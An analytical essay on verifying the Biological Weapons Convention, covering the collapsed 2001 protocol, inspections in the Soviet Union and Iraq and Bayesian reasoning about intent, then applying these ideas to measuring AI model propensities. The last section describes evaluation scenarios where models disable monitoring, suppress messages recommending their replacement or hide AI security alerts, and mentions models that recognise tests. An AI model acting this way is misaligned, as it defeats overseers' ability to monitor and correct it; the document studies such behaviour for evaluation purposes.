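In 1994 the parties set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty. The group held 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. Negotiators put disputed words in square brackets, and a March 1997 draft (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997) bracketed the word "verification". Revill and colleagues, two of whom took part in the talks, recall that most Western governments eventually dropped the term and spoke of "enhancing confidence" in compliance. By their count, the last version of the negotiating text still had more than 1,200 pairs of brackets.

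In 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, replaced this text with a compromise of his own. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, compare it with the existing treaty roughly as follows:

| Need | Treaty with the protocol | Treaty alone |
|---|---|---|
| Information about sites | Mandatory declarations | Yearly reports, often patchy or missing |
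| Routine checks | Visits to randomly selected sites | None |
| Doubts about a declaration | Written questions, a meeting and, if necessary, a visit | No set procedure |
| Suspicion about a site | Investigation of the facility | Consultation, or a complaint to the Security Council |
| Suspicion of an attack | Investigation in the field | Possible UN investigation, if the state concerned invites it |

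States would have had to declare certain biodefence sites, high-containment laboratories, production plants and places working with listed agents. Each country would have received at most seven routine visits a year, each by no more than four people and lasting no more than two days.

Pearson and colleagues worked with an assumed 2,500 declared sites worldwide and a yearly visit rate of 3.6 per cent, or 90 visits a year. If the organisation chose sites evenly at random, a given site would have about a 31 per cent chance of at least one visit in ten years. A government using a declared site for weapons work would run a real risk of a visit, but it could well go a decade without one, and a visit would expose the work only if the visitors noticed something.

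### The American rejection

By the morning of 25 July 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks had backed Tóth's text as the basis for a final agreement. Ambassador Donald Mahley then announced that the United States would not support it, even with changes. His speech, published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), explains why at length. Pearson and colleagues answered it almost line by line.

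Mahley argued chiefly that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance. American officials had considered "the most intrusive and extensive on-site activities physically possible" and concluded that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. If they were right, no amount of extra access would make the BWC verifiable.

Pearson and colleagues reply that no inspection system provides complete information, and that the protocol should be compared with what states have without it, which is press reports and intelligence estimates. They make a persuasive case that the protocol would be useful. If a vaccine plant has ten times the tank capacity that its declared output requires, visitors can ask why, and a poor answer is informative. But their comparison omits the risk that several uneventful visits would make a state look more trustworthy even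 if its weapons laboratory was somewhere else.

The two sides also wanted different things from the protocol. Mahley said a central objective was to uncover illicit activity. Pearson and colleagues point out that the group's mandate, which the United States had accepted in 1994, was to strengthen the Convention and did not include this objective. A system of visits could strengthen the Convention fairly well and still fail to uncover illicit activity.

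Mahley next objected that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of facilities that could be relevant, and that they kept changing. States would declare only some of these, and visitors would see only some of the declared ones, which he called "twice-removed randomness". The reply is that states would declare the most relevant sites rather than a random selection. National surveys had suggested 30 to 50 such sites in Canada, about 40 in Italy and 50 in the five Nordic countries combined.

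That answers the complaint that the system would be unmanageable, but a government could still cheat. If a country had 5,000 laboratories capable of the work and had to declare the 50 most suitable, its government could run a weapons programme in the other 4,950. The protocol would still have made this harder by putting the best facilities at risk of a visit. How much harder depends on how well the work could be done elsewhere. Revill and colleagues judge that making biological weapons capable of mass casualties remains difficult, and probably still takes specialist knowledge, time and resources. They also expect monitoring to become more complicated as knowledge and equipment spread.

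Supporters often cited the CWC as a model, which Mahley thought was a mistake. He argued that the ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so a limited number of recognisable plants make them, and an undeclared one would itself be suspicious. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work. Pearson and colleagues respond that the CWC exempts small producers too, that some chemical weapons use less dangerous ingredients, and that both treaties cover toxins such as ricin. These points are correct, but they mostly show that the CWC is weaker than Mahley suggested, not that biological weapons plants are easier to recognise.

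He also complained that most visits would go to the countries least likely to be making weapons, because those countries have the most biotechnology. Pearson and colleagues accept this, but argue that states would never agree to a treaty that singled out suspects. Routine inspections under the CWC are also concentrated in countries with large chemical industries. This concentration seems acceptable in exchange for wide participation, provided that some other procedure can reach the suspicious cases. The protocol provided for investigations that could do so, although Pearson and colleagues expected them to be extremely rare.

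The remaining American objections were mainly about secrets. A visitor who learned a plant's capacity might work out the company's market and profits. If the company covered up its equipment, rivals could say that it had something to hide. Mahley saw a dilemma in biodefence, where narrow declarations would let a cheat conceal its work but complete ones would expose the defender's own secrets.

Supporters could point to trial visits. Pearson and colleagues list eleven reports of them, covering sites in countries as different as Switzerland and Iran and including two biodefence facilities. They say the visits showed minimal risk to secrets. They also quote Mahley's own testimony from September 2000 that the United States had not lost sensitive information through CWC inspections and that he was confident of achieving equal protection for biology. On the biodefence dilemma, they note that the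 United States itself had argued for narrower declarations. These are strong replies about secrecy, but a visit that reveals no trade secrets might also fail to reveal a weapons programme.

Pearson and colleagues are less convincing when they point out that the US Food and Drug Administration already made about 22,000 inspections a year, compared with at most seven under the protocol. An American drug company has more reason to worry about one foreign visitor, who might pass information to a competitor, than about another visit from its own regulator. The trial visits also did not prove that a government would be comfortable opening every secret biodefence project, and a copied Soviet bomb would have been hard to explain.

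In his speech, Mahley also attacked some delegations' demands that states give up other export controls once the protocol was in force. Pearson and colleagues reply that the compromise text contained no such requirement. It obliged states to review their laws on transfers and strengthen them if necessary.

The talks collapsed after the speech. James Leonard, a former American ambassador to the disarmament talks in Geneva, had told Congress two weeks earlier that completing the protocol would improve American security despite its flaws, according to International Information Programs (2001), a State Department news service. But American support might not have saved the protocol. Revill and colleagues write that the negotiating group was still some way from agreeing on a robust system. China, Iran, Pakistan and several others had wanted to return to the older text, with all its brackets around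 disputed wording.

### What exists instead

In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange annual reports known as confidence-building measures. They began doing so in 1987 and expanded the reports in 1991. The reports cover topics including high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. In a typical recent year, only around half of the parties have sent one. Nobody has the job of checking whether the reports are true. Other governments may still notice that a laboratory has disappeared from one year's report or that a report contradicts a published paper.

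A state with a specific worry can ask for consultations under Article V. Cuba did so in 1997, claiming that an American aircraft had released crop-eating insects over the island. The United States said that the pilot had released smoke to make the plane visible to another aircraft. Cuba did have an infestation, but the parties could not determine definitively what had caused it.

Article VI covers complaints to the Security Council and obliges the parties to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. The article does not specify what evidence would be enough or who would investigate. Revill and colleagues recommend that the parties work out procedures for both articles, because even excellent technology is of little use without an accepted way to decide when to apply it.

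The UN Secretary-General can also investigate the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, and keeps a list of experts and laboratories to help. Investigators can look for patients, environmental samples and witnesses, which are easier to find after an attack than before one. Even Mahley, who doubted that visits could reveal much, said that the effects of a weapons programme, such as disease outbreaks, were among the less ambiguous kinds of evidence. These investigations have so far concerned chemical weapons. In 2013 the UN team confirmed that someone had used sarin at Ghouta, but it had no mandate to determine who.

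This mechanism does not cover a state that is only making or storing biological weapons. Investigators also need access to the site of the attack, and the government that controls it may refuse.

### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and later that year used the treaty's complaint procedures to allege that public health and veterinary laboratories in Ukraine were part of a biological weapons programme. The United States had helped to fund the laboratories since 2005, under a programme that grew out of efforts to secure dangerous materials after the Soviet Union's collapse. Ukraine and the United States said that the laboratories diagnosed diseases and watched for outbreaks.

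Both sides agreed that the laboratories existed, had received American money and in some cases held dangerous pathogens, but they disagreed about the laboratories' purpose. The World Health Organization said in March that it had advised Ukraine to destroy high-threat pathogens in case the fighting released them. Russia presented orders to destroy samples as evidence of a cover-up. A public health laboratory in a war zone and a weapons laboratory expecting inspectors would both have reason to destroy their samples, so the destruction was weak evidence of either purpose.

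Russia first called a consultative meeting under Article V. The parties met in Geneva in September and could not agree on a conclusion. In October Russia complained to the Security Council, the first time a state had used Article VI. It proposed a commission of all 15 Council members, including Russia itself and one of the states it had accused. On 2 November, Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without a veto.

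Most governments evidently found the case too weak to support. UN disarmament officials had said they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, though they had no mandate or capacity to investigate one. The Council declined to set up a commission, but it did not examine the laboratories and clear them, and Russia has been free to keep repeating the accusation.

A permanent inspectorate could have compared the laboratories' stocks and records with their declarations. This might have persuaded undecided governments, though probably not Russia, which could have said the incriminating samples were already gone. The complaint procedure would work even worse against a permanent member of the UN Security Council with something to hide, because that member could veto an investigation.

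### The working group

Verification was off the formal agenda for two decades after the protocol failed. According to CBW Events, the United States proposed a new working group in 2021. The parties created one at their review conference in December 2022. Its mandate, reproduced in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), covers seven topics, one of which is compliance and verification. The group decides by consensus, so any party can block its report.

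By the end of the August 2026 session, delegations had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft report's text, either formally or in informal talks. The report may be further from completion than this sounds, because agreement on individual paragraphs is provisional and binds no state if the whole report fails, and the unresolved passages include some of the most contentious. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out transfer controls, where some states want easier access to materials and technology and others want to keep the right to refuse. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions.

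The draft would create another group, open to all parties, to continue discussing verification. Delegates argued in August about whether the group could consider legally binding arrangements, but they accepted almost all of the text on what it would discuss. A United Nations transcript records this text as a Dutch-led compromise based on Article I, covering prohibited activities, agents and toxins "including quantities", and equipment and means of delivery. Even a successful report would leave states discussing what to verify more than 50 years after the treaty entered into force.

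The working group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, and its report is meant to go to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that he was optimistic but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

### What verification is supposed to achieve

The four experts in *The Focus and Function of BWC Verification* disagree about what a verification system should be for. Ajey Lele, an Indian defence analyst, wants it to detect covert work and so deter states from attempting it. He thinks this requires analysing both capabilities and intent. Anastasia Malygina of Saint Petersburg State University puts more weight on mandatory declarations and checking that they are correct and complete. She would start with declarations, then add inspections, and expand both after five years.

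Jeremy Littlewood, a policy analyst in Canada, gives priority to establishing whether someone has used a biological weapon. For other violations, he would vary the scrutiny by state. He notes that fewer than 10 per cent of parties have faced allegations of offensive work, so intrusive inspections of all of them would be more of a burden than a benefit. Varying the scrutiny would use inspectors' time better than random visits, but it conflicts with Malygina's condition that verification be non-discriminatory. India asked for similar wording in the August talks. Someone would also have to decide which states were suspicious, and the dispute over Ukraine suggests that states might not agree.

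Shearer would give up on verifying compliance as a whole, because there is too much biological activity to assess. He proposes that states agree to concrete duties, such as passing certain laws, submitting reports and accepting routine inspections, and that inspectors check whether states have performed them. Deciding whether a particular activity is permitted would be a separate task. Inspectors could carry out this scheme, but a government could pass every law on the list and still run a secret laboratory. Performing the duties is therefore good evidence against carelessness but much weaker evidence against deliberate deception.

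*Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Zakaria and Naik, 2025), a proposal published by the International Science Council, treats verification as a process of judging compliance that should not end in a yes or a no. A designated body would combine the annual reports with public health data, information on national laws and open sources such as scientific publications. It would look for warning signs, including strange outbreaks and unusual purchases of laboratory equipment, and could also use inspections. It would then grade each state on a scale that includes "in compliance", "in process of building compliance" and "purposeful non-compliance", and states could appeal.

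One benefit is that a poor country with no biosecurity law would not receive the same verdict as a country hiding a weapons plant. The proposal also links its assessments to technical assistance, which the poor country needs. But a single scale combines how well a state carries out its duties, how likely it is to be making weapons and how sure the assessors are. A rich state with excellent laws and a secret weapons programme would do well on the first measure and very badly on the second. Assessors would also still have to judge intent before giving the grade of "purposeful non-compliance".

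An invented example shows how judging by degrees could work. Suppose that 2 per cent of states have a secret weapons programme. A certain pattern of purchases and missing publications appears in 60 per cent of those states and in 5 per cent of the others. The probability that a state showing the pattern has a programme is:

> (0.02 × 0.60) ÷ (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.20

A 20 per cent probability is too low for an accusation but high enough to justify asking for a visit. Suppose that visitors are dissatisfied after visiting half of the states with a programme and one in ten of those without, and that these rates do not depend on the earlier evidence. A bad visit would then raise the probability to about 55 per cent, and a good one would lower it to about 12 per cent. The good visit would be worthwhile, even though the state would still look more suspicious than it did before anyone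 noticed the purchases.

Finding the right numbers is harder than doing the arithmetic. Investigators have confirmed so few secret biological programmes that nobody knows how often violators show a given warning sign, so a real assessment would depend heavily on guesses. Testers of AI models have an advantage because they can deliberately train a model to misbehave and measure how often their tests catch it.

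## How investigators inferred purpose in the Soviet Union and Iraq

In the 1990s, foreign investigators went to the Soviet Union, Russia and Iraq to find out whether these states had been making biological weapons. The BWC has no inspectors, so the investigators worked under separate arrangements. The Soviet and Iraqi governments both denied having a weapons programme and had civilian explanations for most of what the investigators found.

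The investigators were largely right about what each country had done in the past. But in 2002 American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had biological weapons at the time.

### The Soviet cover organisation

In 1973, the year after it signed the BWC, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian but researched, developed and produced biological weapons. Its civilian cover gave it an ordinary reason to own fermenters (tanks for growing microbes) and collections of dangerous bacteria.

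Western governments became suspicious after anthrax spores escaped from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. By the mid-1980s the United States and Britain had plenty of intelligence pointing to an offensive programme, but their leaders took the matter up only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late 1989. President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher then confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who invited American and British experts to visit.

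A second defector, Kanatjan Alibekov (later known as Ken Alibek), had been a deputy director of Biopreparat and had a better overview of its work than Pasechnik. He took part in the early visits on the Soviet side and later confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the visitors.

### What the visitors saw

The experts went to four institutes in January 1991, choosing places that Pasechnik knew well. The two sides had first negotiated at length over details such as access and vaccinations, which gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At three of the institutes, the visitors met with the following:

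| Institute | What was there | How the hosts responded |
|---|---|---|
| Obolensk | Chambers for testing airborne germs, and plague laboratories | Refused entry to parts of the building, citing quarantine |
| Koltsovo | Smallpox virus, and a chamber suitable for spreading viruses by explosion | Technical staff admitted research on smallpox, then senior officials denied it |
| Leningrad | Test chambers and enclosed milling machines | Said the chambers were for agricultural projects and the mills were for grinding salt |

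Some of these explanations were possible, since a mill that grinds dried bacteria can also grind salt, but grinding salt doesn't require enclosing the mill to protect workers. The contradiction at Koltsovo was probably more damaging, because an institute with nothing to hide would have little reason to deny what its own staff had just said.

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological weapons programme for 20 years, as Paris recounts in *The Expansion of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2002). That September, Russia, Britain and the United States reached the Trilateral Agreement. Russia said it had ended offensive research, and agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time.

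The American and British teams visited four sites in October 1993 and January 1994. At three, they found signs of weapons work since 1975, including large-scale production in hardened buildings and space for lines that could fill weapons. These signs were good evidence of past Soviet weapons work, though no "smoking gun", but much weaker evidence about whether Russia had stopped. Some plants had switched to peaceful work, but at least partly because they needed the money.

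### How Soviet officials read American laboratories

Many Soviet officials believed that American biodefence was a cover for an offensive programme, and this belief was one reason the Soviet programme continued.

In December 1991 a Soviet team visited four American sites. It saw derelict weapons-filling lines and decaying storage bunkers at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, partly dismantled test chambers at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and working outdoor test grids at Dugway in Utah. The team claimed that the United States had mothballed its weapons capability and could bring it back.

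Most of this equipment was left over from the programme that Nixon had ended in 1969, and the test grids had since been used for defensive work. The Soviet reading had some basis, because an abandoned filling line looks much like one kept for later use. It also suited Moscow, which could answer the Western accusation with one of its own. Alibek, who was on the tour, later wrote that it convinced him the Americans had no offensive programme.

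A mistaken belief about another state's purpose can therefore help cause a real violation. Openness might correct the belief, as it did for Alibek, but it does not help much if the visiting government has a reason to keep making the accusation.

### Why the visits stopped

Gorbachev's invitation had asked for nothing in return, but by late 1990 the Soviet side expected return visits, and these caused problems for the West. In February 1994, Russian visitors went to two American sites owned by the drug company Pfizer. One was a disused plant in Indiana where the United States had prepared to make anthrax weapons in the Second World War. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let the Russians in. The drug industry's anger over the visits later helped lead the United States to reject the BWC protocol.

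The teams could visit only four sites in Russia, and the Russians defined a site by its legal boundaries. To look at a suspicious building next door, the teams had to give up a visit somewhere else. Later rules limited each visit to two days. Russia also refused to open its military biological sites, and its account of the old programme fell far short of what the Americans and British expected.

Talks gradually stopped after 1995, as other business with Russia took priority. They ended with a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the Americans never answered. Britain and the United States had confirmed much of what Pasechnik told them, but could not determine whether Russia was complying with the treaty.

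### Al Hakam

Investigators in Iraq had much stronger powers. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons and created a Special Commission to check that it did. The inspectors could go anywhere without notice, copy records, interview staff and take samples.

Iraq denied having a biological weapons programme, then in August 1991 admitted to some military research. By then it had cleaned its production sites, removed the records and prepared cover stories, according to the *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) by UNMOVIC, which took over the inspections in 1999.

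Iraq's main plant for producing biological weapons agents was Al Hakam, in the desert south-west of Baghdad. Iraq claimed the plant was for making single-cell protein, an animal feed produced from microbes. When inspectors first visited in September 1991, they noticed air defences, bunkers and buildings set unusually far apart, and they found the economic case for the product weak. But their samples tested negative for biological weapons agents.

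The inspectors also thought the plant was too unsafe for growing dangerous germs, because it had so little equipment for containing them. They were judging it by the safety standards they knew from home. Iraq later explained that it had accepted some risk of contamination.

The inspectors did worse at a vaccine plant at Al Dawrah, on the edge of Baghdad, which they visited between 1991 and 1995 and concluded was legitimate. Iraq had used it for about two months before the war to make some 5,400 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin, a poison that paralyses the muscles. The plant had needed only minor changes to make the toxin, and the inspectors had not sampled its equipment extensively. Their conclusion was a false certification, even though the plant had made vaccines.

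### The missing growth medium

The case against Iraq came mostly from its purchases of growth medium, the nutrients on which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq imported nearly 39,000 kg of it in 1988, supposedly for hospitals to use in diagnosing infections. In April 1995 the inspectors explained in a report from the United Nations (1995) why they did not believe this. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year:

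> 39,000 ÷ 200 = 195 years' supply

The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for four to five years, in which time the hospitals would have used at most 1,000 kg.

The packaging also did not fit hospital use. Growth medium spoils soon after opening, so hospitals normally buy it in packs of up to a kilogram, but these imports came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. The types of medium were suitable for producing anthrax and botulinum toxin, and did not include those that hospitals use most.

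The inspectors could account for only about 22 of the 39 tonnes of the medium. Iraq said the order had been a mistake, and that the other 17 tonnes had gone to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed the medium and the paperwork after the war. But nobody had sent these hospitals replacements, although Iraq still had plenty of the same medium in storage. The Ministry of Health had also bought its usual small quantities throughout the period. The inspectors concluded that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had used some of the medium to make biological weapons agents.

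### The admissions of 1995

On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced two agents in bulk at Al Hakam, but denied putting any into weapons. On 4 August it repeated this denial in a supposedly complete declaration. Three days later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan.

Iraq's government blamed Kamel for hiding the evidence and gave a very different account, admitting that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (October 1995), Iraq declared making at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin, 8,500 litres of anthrax and 2,200 litres of aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer.

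The inspectors had therefore obtained Iraq's admission of bulk production five weeks before Kamel defected, largely by asking what had happened to the growth medium. The weapons and the vaccine plant's role came to light only because of his defection. The inspectors had already encountered some of the evidence in October 1991, when they supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs without realising that Iraq had made them for biological agents.

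The inspectors also had to revise their view of Iraq's chemical weapons. In June 1995, the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) reported that they were "confident" they had a good overall picture of the chemical programme. By October they had concluded that Iraq had produced the nerve agent VX on an industrial scale and had deceived them about it.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule specifies how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds:

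> odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the suspicion is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the suspicion is false. The prior is the probability someone gives the suspicion before seeing the evidence.

Suppose that analysts give a state a 10 per cent chance of having a weapons programme, which is odds of 1 to 9. They then discover a huge import of growth medium, and judge that this is 20 times as likely if the state has a programme as if it does not:

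> 1/9 × 20 = 20/9, which is a probability of 20 ÷ 29 ≈ 69 per cent

Counting gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 such states, 100 would have a programme. If 60 per cent of those and 3 per cent of the other 900 made such an import, the importers would be 60 states with a programme and 27 without one. About 69 per cent of the importers would therefore have a programme, and if investigators accused them all, nearly a third of the accusations would be false.

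A good cover story makes the evidence likely whether or not a state has a weapons programme. Suppose analysts find a vaccine plant with fermenters. If 60 per cent of states with a programme have such a plant, and so do 50 per cent of states without one, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2. The probability that the state has a programme rises from 10 per cent to about 12 per cent.

Iraq's story about the hospitals fit the facts, but it was much less effective because it required several unlikely things to have happened. Suppose an innocent Iraq had a one in five chance of ordering so much medium by mistake, a one in five chance of then losing the missing 17 tonnes in riots, and a one in five chance of also losing the records. If these chances are independent, the chance of all three happening is one in 125.

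Cover-ups also weaken the evidence from a clean inspection. Take the state with a 69 per cent probability of having a programme, and suppose that innocent states always pass inspection. If inspectors would catch 80 per cent of programmes, a clean result lowers the probability to 31 per cent. If the state could hide a programme well enough to pass 90 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers it only to 67 per cent. The negative samples from Al Hakam were weak evidence for this reason, as good test results would be from an AI model that could recognise its tests.

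The answer also depends on the prior, which is often hard to choose. Paxton's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024) cites a historical study of 44 countries suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915. It found that 23 had or probably had a programme at some point, 18 probably never did, and three only considered it. With a prior of 50 per cent, the growth medium would bring the probability to 95 per cent. But other governments presumably suspected many of these countries because of evidence such as strange imports, so an analyst who used this prior and then added the imports might count the same evidence twice.

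### Evidence that separated weapons work from its cover stories

Contradictions between records were useful because a false account is hard to keep consistent. For example, Iraq claimed that wartime bombing had destroyed four container-filling machines at Salman Pak, its declared research site, but it had earlier declared that it moved all the equipment out before the bombing and lost none there. Iraq also handed over documents about the growth medium that it later admitted it had "recreated". Honest organisations also lose papers and make mistakes, so a single contradiction would not have been enough.

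Imports without a plausible use were stronger evidence, partly because foreign suppliers had their own records, which Iraq could not alter. The United Nations (2003) reports that information from former suppliers contributed to the inspectors' case in 1995. One such import was a dryer that Iraq said was for making a biological pesticide. It could produce particles of 1 to 10 micrometres, which suits a biological weapon but not a pesticide.

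Secrecy was evidence of a weapons programme when it was out of proportion to a site's claimed purpose. Al Hakam was supposedly going to be one of the largest animal-feed plants of its kind in the world, yet Iraq could not produce any public announcement of it. No foreign contractor had visited, and Iraq had falsified the paperwork for a fermenter to hide its destination. An animal-feed company would not normally need such secrecy. Secrecy at a defence laboratory or a drug company is much weaker evidence, as Pfizer's reaction to the Russian visitors shows.

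Human sources could tell investigators a programme's purpose directly, whereas samples and invoices only let them infer it. Pasechnik was especially valuable because he named places and equipment that visitors could then check. But sources can lie, and other governments' intelligence about Iraq was poor even before 2002. Those governments sent UN inspectors to several suspected biological weapons sites, none of which had been involved. Their lists omitted Al Hakam and the vaccine plant, both of which were involved.

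### The false accusation of 2002 and 2003

UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq*, American intelligence agencies told Congress in 1999 that they had no direct evidence of renewed weapons work, but that it "must be regarded as likely" given Iraq's past behaviour. This was a reasonable assumption about a government that had lied to inspectors for four years. But in an official estimate of October 2002, the agencies went from believing that Iraq could have biological weapons to stating that it had them.

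The change relied mainly on an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion, he claimed that Iraq had built seven mobile production units to evade inspectors and that three had begun making biological agents. German intelligence controlled access to him. American military intelligence circulated almost 100 of his reports, but the CIA never had access to him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. The WMD Commission (2005), an official American inquiry, found that military intelligence had not tried to validate his claims.

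A hundred reports from one man are weaker evidence than a hundred reports from independent sources. If a claim starts with a probability of 10 per cent, one report with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise it to 69 per cent, and a second such report from an independent source would raise it to 98 per cent. If the first source only repeated himself, the probability would stay at 69 per cent.

Even that assumes Curveball was trustworthy. Suppose, as in the counting example, that an honest source would report a programme 60 per cent of the time if there was one and 3 per cent of the time if there was not. Suppose also that there is an even chance the source is a fabricator, who would report a programme 60 per cent of the time whether or not there was one. The probability of a report when there is no programme is then 31.5 per cent, the average of 3 and 60. The likelihood ratio drops to about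 1.9, and the report raises the probability of a programme only from 10 to 17 per cent. Checking whether Curveball was honest would have been far more useful than collecting another 50 reports from him.

One warning sign was a wall, visible in satellite images, that blocked the route Curveball said the vehicles took at one site. American analysts speculated that the wall might be temporary and put there to deceive them. If they would have counted a clear route as support for his story, they should have counted the wall against it. UN inspectors visited the site in February 2003 and found that the wall was permanent.

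The Carnegie Endowment (2005) also describes how the CIA removed two analysts from their positions for "causing waves" by questioning Curveball's reliability. One of them had reported doubts from Iraq after the invasion. Agreement among analysts is much less informative if those who disagree lose their jobs.

The other main argument was that Iraq had never properly accounted for its old materials. This was true, and the gaps in its accounts had been good evidence of a past programme. But Iraq had secretly destroyed its biological weapons in 1991, along with many of the records, so it would have struggled to account for them whether or not it still had any. The gaps were therefore weak evidence that it had weapons in 2002. UNMOVIC called the remaining gaps a "residue of uncertainty" and found no evidence that Iraq had resumed biological weapons work after 1991.

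The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003 and found no biological weapons and no mobile laboratories for making them. The WMD Commission concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all of" their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq had tried to preserve parts of its biological programme after the Gulf War but had abandoned it by 1996, when Al Hakam was destroyed. A former member of the programme told the group that about 550 kg of the supposedly lost growth medium had gone into anthrax that Iraq made before the 1991 war and never declared. The inspectors had therefore been right to distrust Iraq's figures, even though the missing medium did not mean that Iraq still had weapons.

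The Iraq Survey Group also saw signs that the government hoped to restart the programme one day, so the Americans may have been partly right about Iraq's long-term intent even though they were wrong about its weapons.

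## How a model's propensity is defined and measured

Investigators in Iraq had to infer a government's purpose from drums of growth medium and missing paperwork. Testers of AI models start from a better position, because a propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, and they can count how often a model does so.

### How far propensity resembles intent

Two models that each disable their monitoring in 2 per cent of a certain kind of task have the same propensity in that kind of task, even if one misread its instructions and the other pursued a goal of its own. Nobody has seen how either model would behave in situations that the testers did not try. Propensity differs from a government's intent, which depends on its purpose, so two governments can hold identical stocks of bacteria with different intents.

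Purpose therefore matters again when a tester tries to predict behaviour in those untested situations. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that interferes with attempts to shut it down much less often than other models do. The model may have a weaker tendency to preserve itself, or a weaker tendency to interfere with any process that people have set up. Both explanations fit the count, but they lead to different predictions for a threat that doesn't look like a shutdown, such as an email recommending that the company replace the model. A tester can compare them by running the model in that situation.

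Models also have an advantage over officials, who can change their plans overnight, because a model's propensity will be the same next year if its weights, instructions, tools and stored data are unchanged and it is used in the same situations.

### The developer's intent and the customer's instructions

A cylinder of chlorine has no tendencies, so applying the treaties requires judging only its holder. An AI model has propensities, which can differ from its developer's intentions. Training gives only indirect control over behaviour, so a developer may sincerely want a model to respect its limits and still release one that often breaks them. The developer's good intentions are therefore weak evidence about the model. A good propensity result is also weak evidence about the developer, because one with bad plans could submit a well-behaved model for testing and retrain it the following week.

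Customers can also influence a model's propensity, which can change with its standing instructions (the system prompt), its tools and further training. Larger successors may also behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of the company's own risk assessment that propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

### The formula

A model's propensity towards a behaviour is the average, over a stated distribution of situations, of the probability of that behaviour:

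> propensity = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each w is the share of one type of situation in the distribution, and the shares add up to 1. Each p is the probability that the model shows the behaviour in that type of situation. p is a probability because models normally generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different actions.

Suppose that a certificate limits attempts to disable monitoring to one in 10,000 tasks. A model makes such an attempt in one in 100,000 ordinary tasks, but in one in 200 tasks where the monitoring blocks something it needs in order to finish. A travel agency and a software company both use it:

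| Customer | Ordinary tasks | Blocked tasks | Propensity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agency | 99% | 1% | 0.6 in 10,000 | Pass |
| Software company | 95% | 5% | 2.6 in 10,000 | Fail |

The sums are:

> 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.005 ≈ 0.00006
>
> 0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.005 ≈ 0.00026

The model is the same in both rows. It passes if blocked tasks make up less than about 1.8 per cent of the mix, and otherwise fails. A developer could get a pass by putting few blocked tasks in the test, without miscounting anything. The certificate could also go out of date with no change to the model, if customers started giving it different work.

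An average can also hide a dangerous situation. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* suggests weighting each scenario by its likelihood, reporting how much the propensity varies between scenarios and, if it varies a lot, giving separate figures for separate conditions. The certificate for this model would state both rates, one in 100,000 and one in 200, and each customer could combine them using its own mix of work. This seems better than a single figure, but it only covers the types of situation the testers thought of. If they missed a type that makes up one task in 10,000, and the model always disables its monitoring there, that type alone would use up the whole limit.

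### Changing one feature at a time

To show that a model can misbehave, researchers have often searched for a scenario in which it does. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* notes the criticisms that a deliberate search does not show how common the behaviour is in ordinary use, and that the behaviour may have an innocent explanation, such as conflicting instructions. *Propensity Inference* tries to distinguish between possible explanations by changing features of a scenario and measuring how the model's behaviour changes.

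Järviniemi and colleagues built 11 test environments where models could behave in "unsanctioned" ways, which roughly means acting on their own in ways people would disapprove of. In one, a model picks out important messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing it. In another, it filters spam and can mark a security alert about AI as junk. The team avoided the word "misaligned" because it suggests that the model behaves this way because its values differ from people's.

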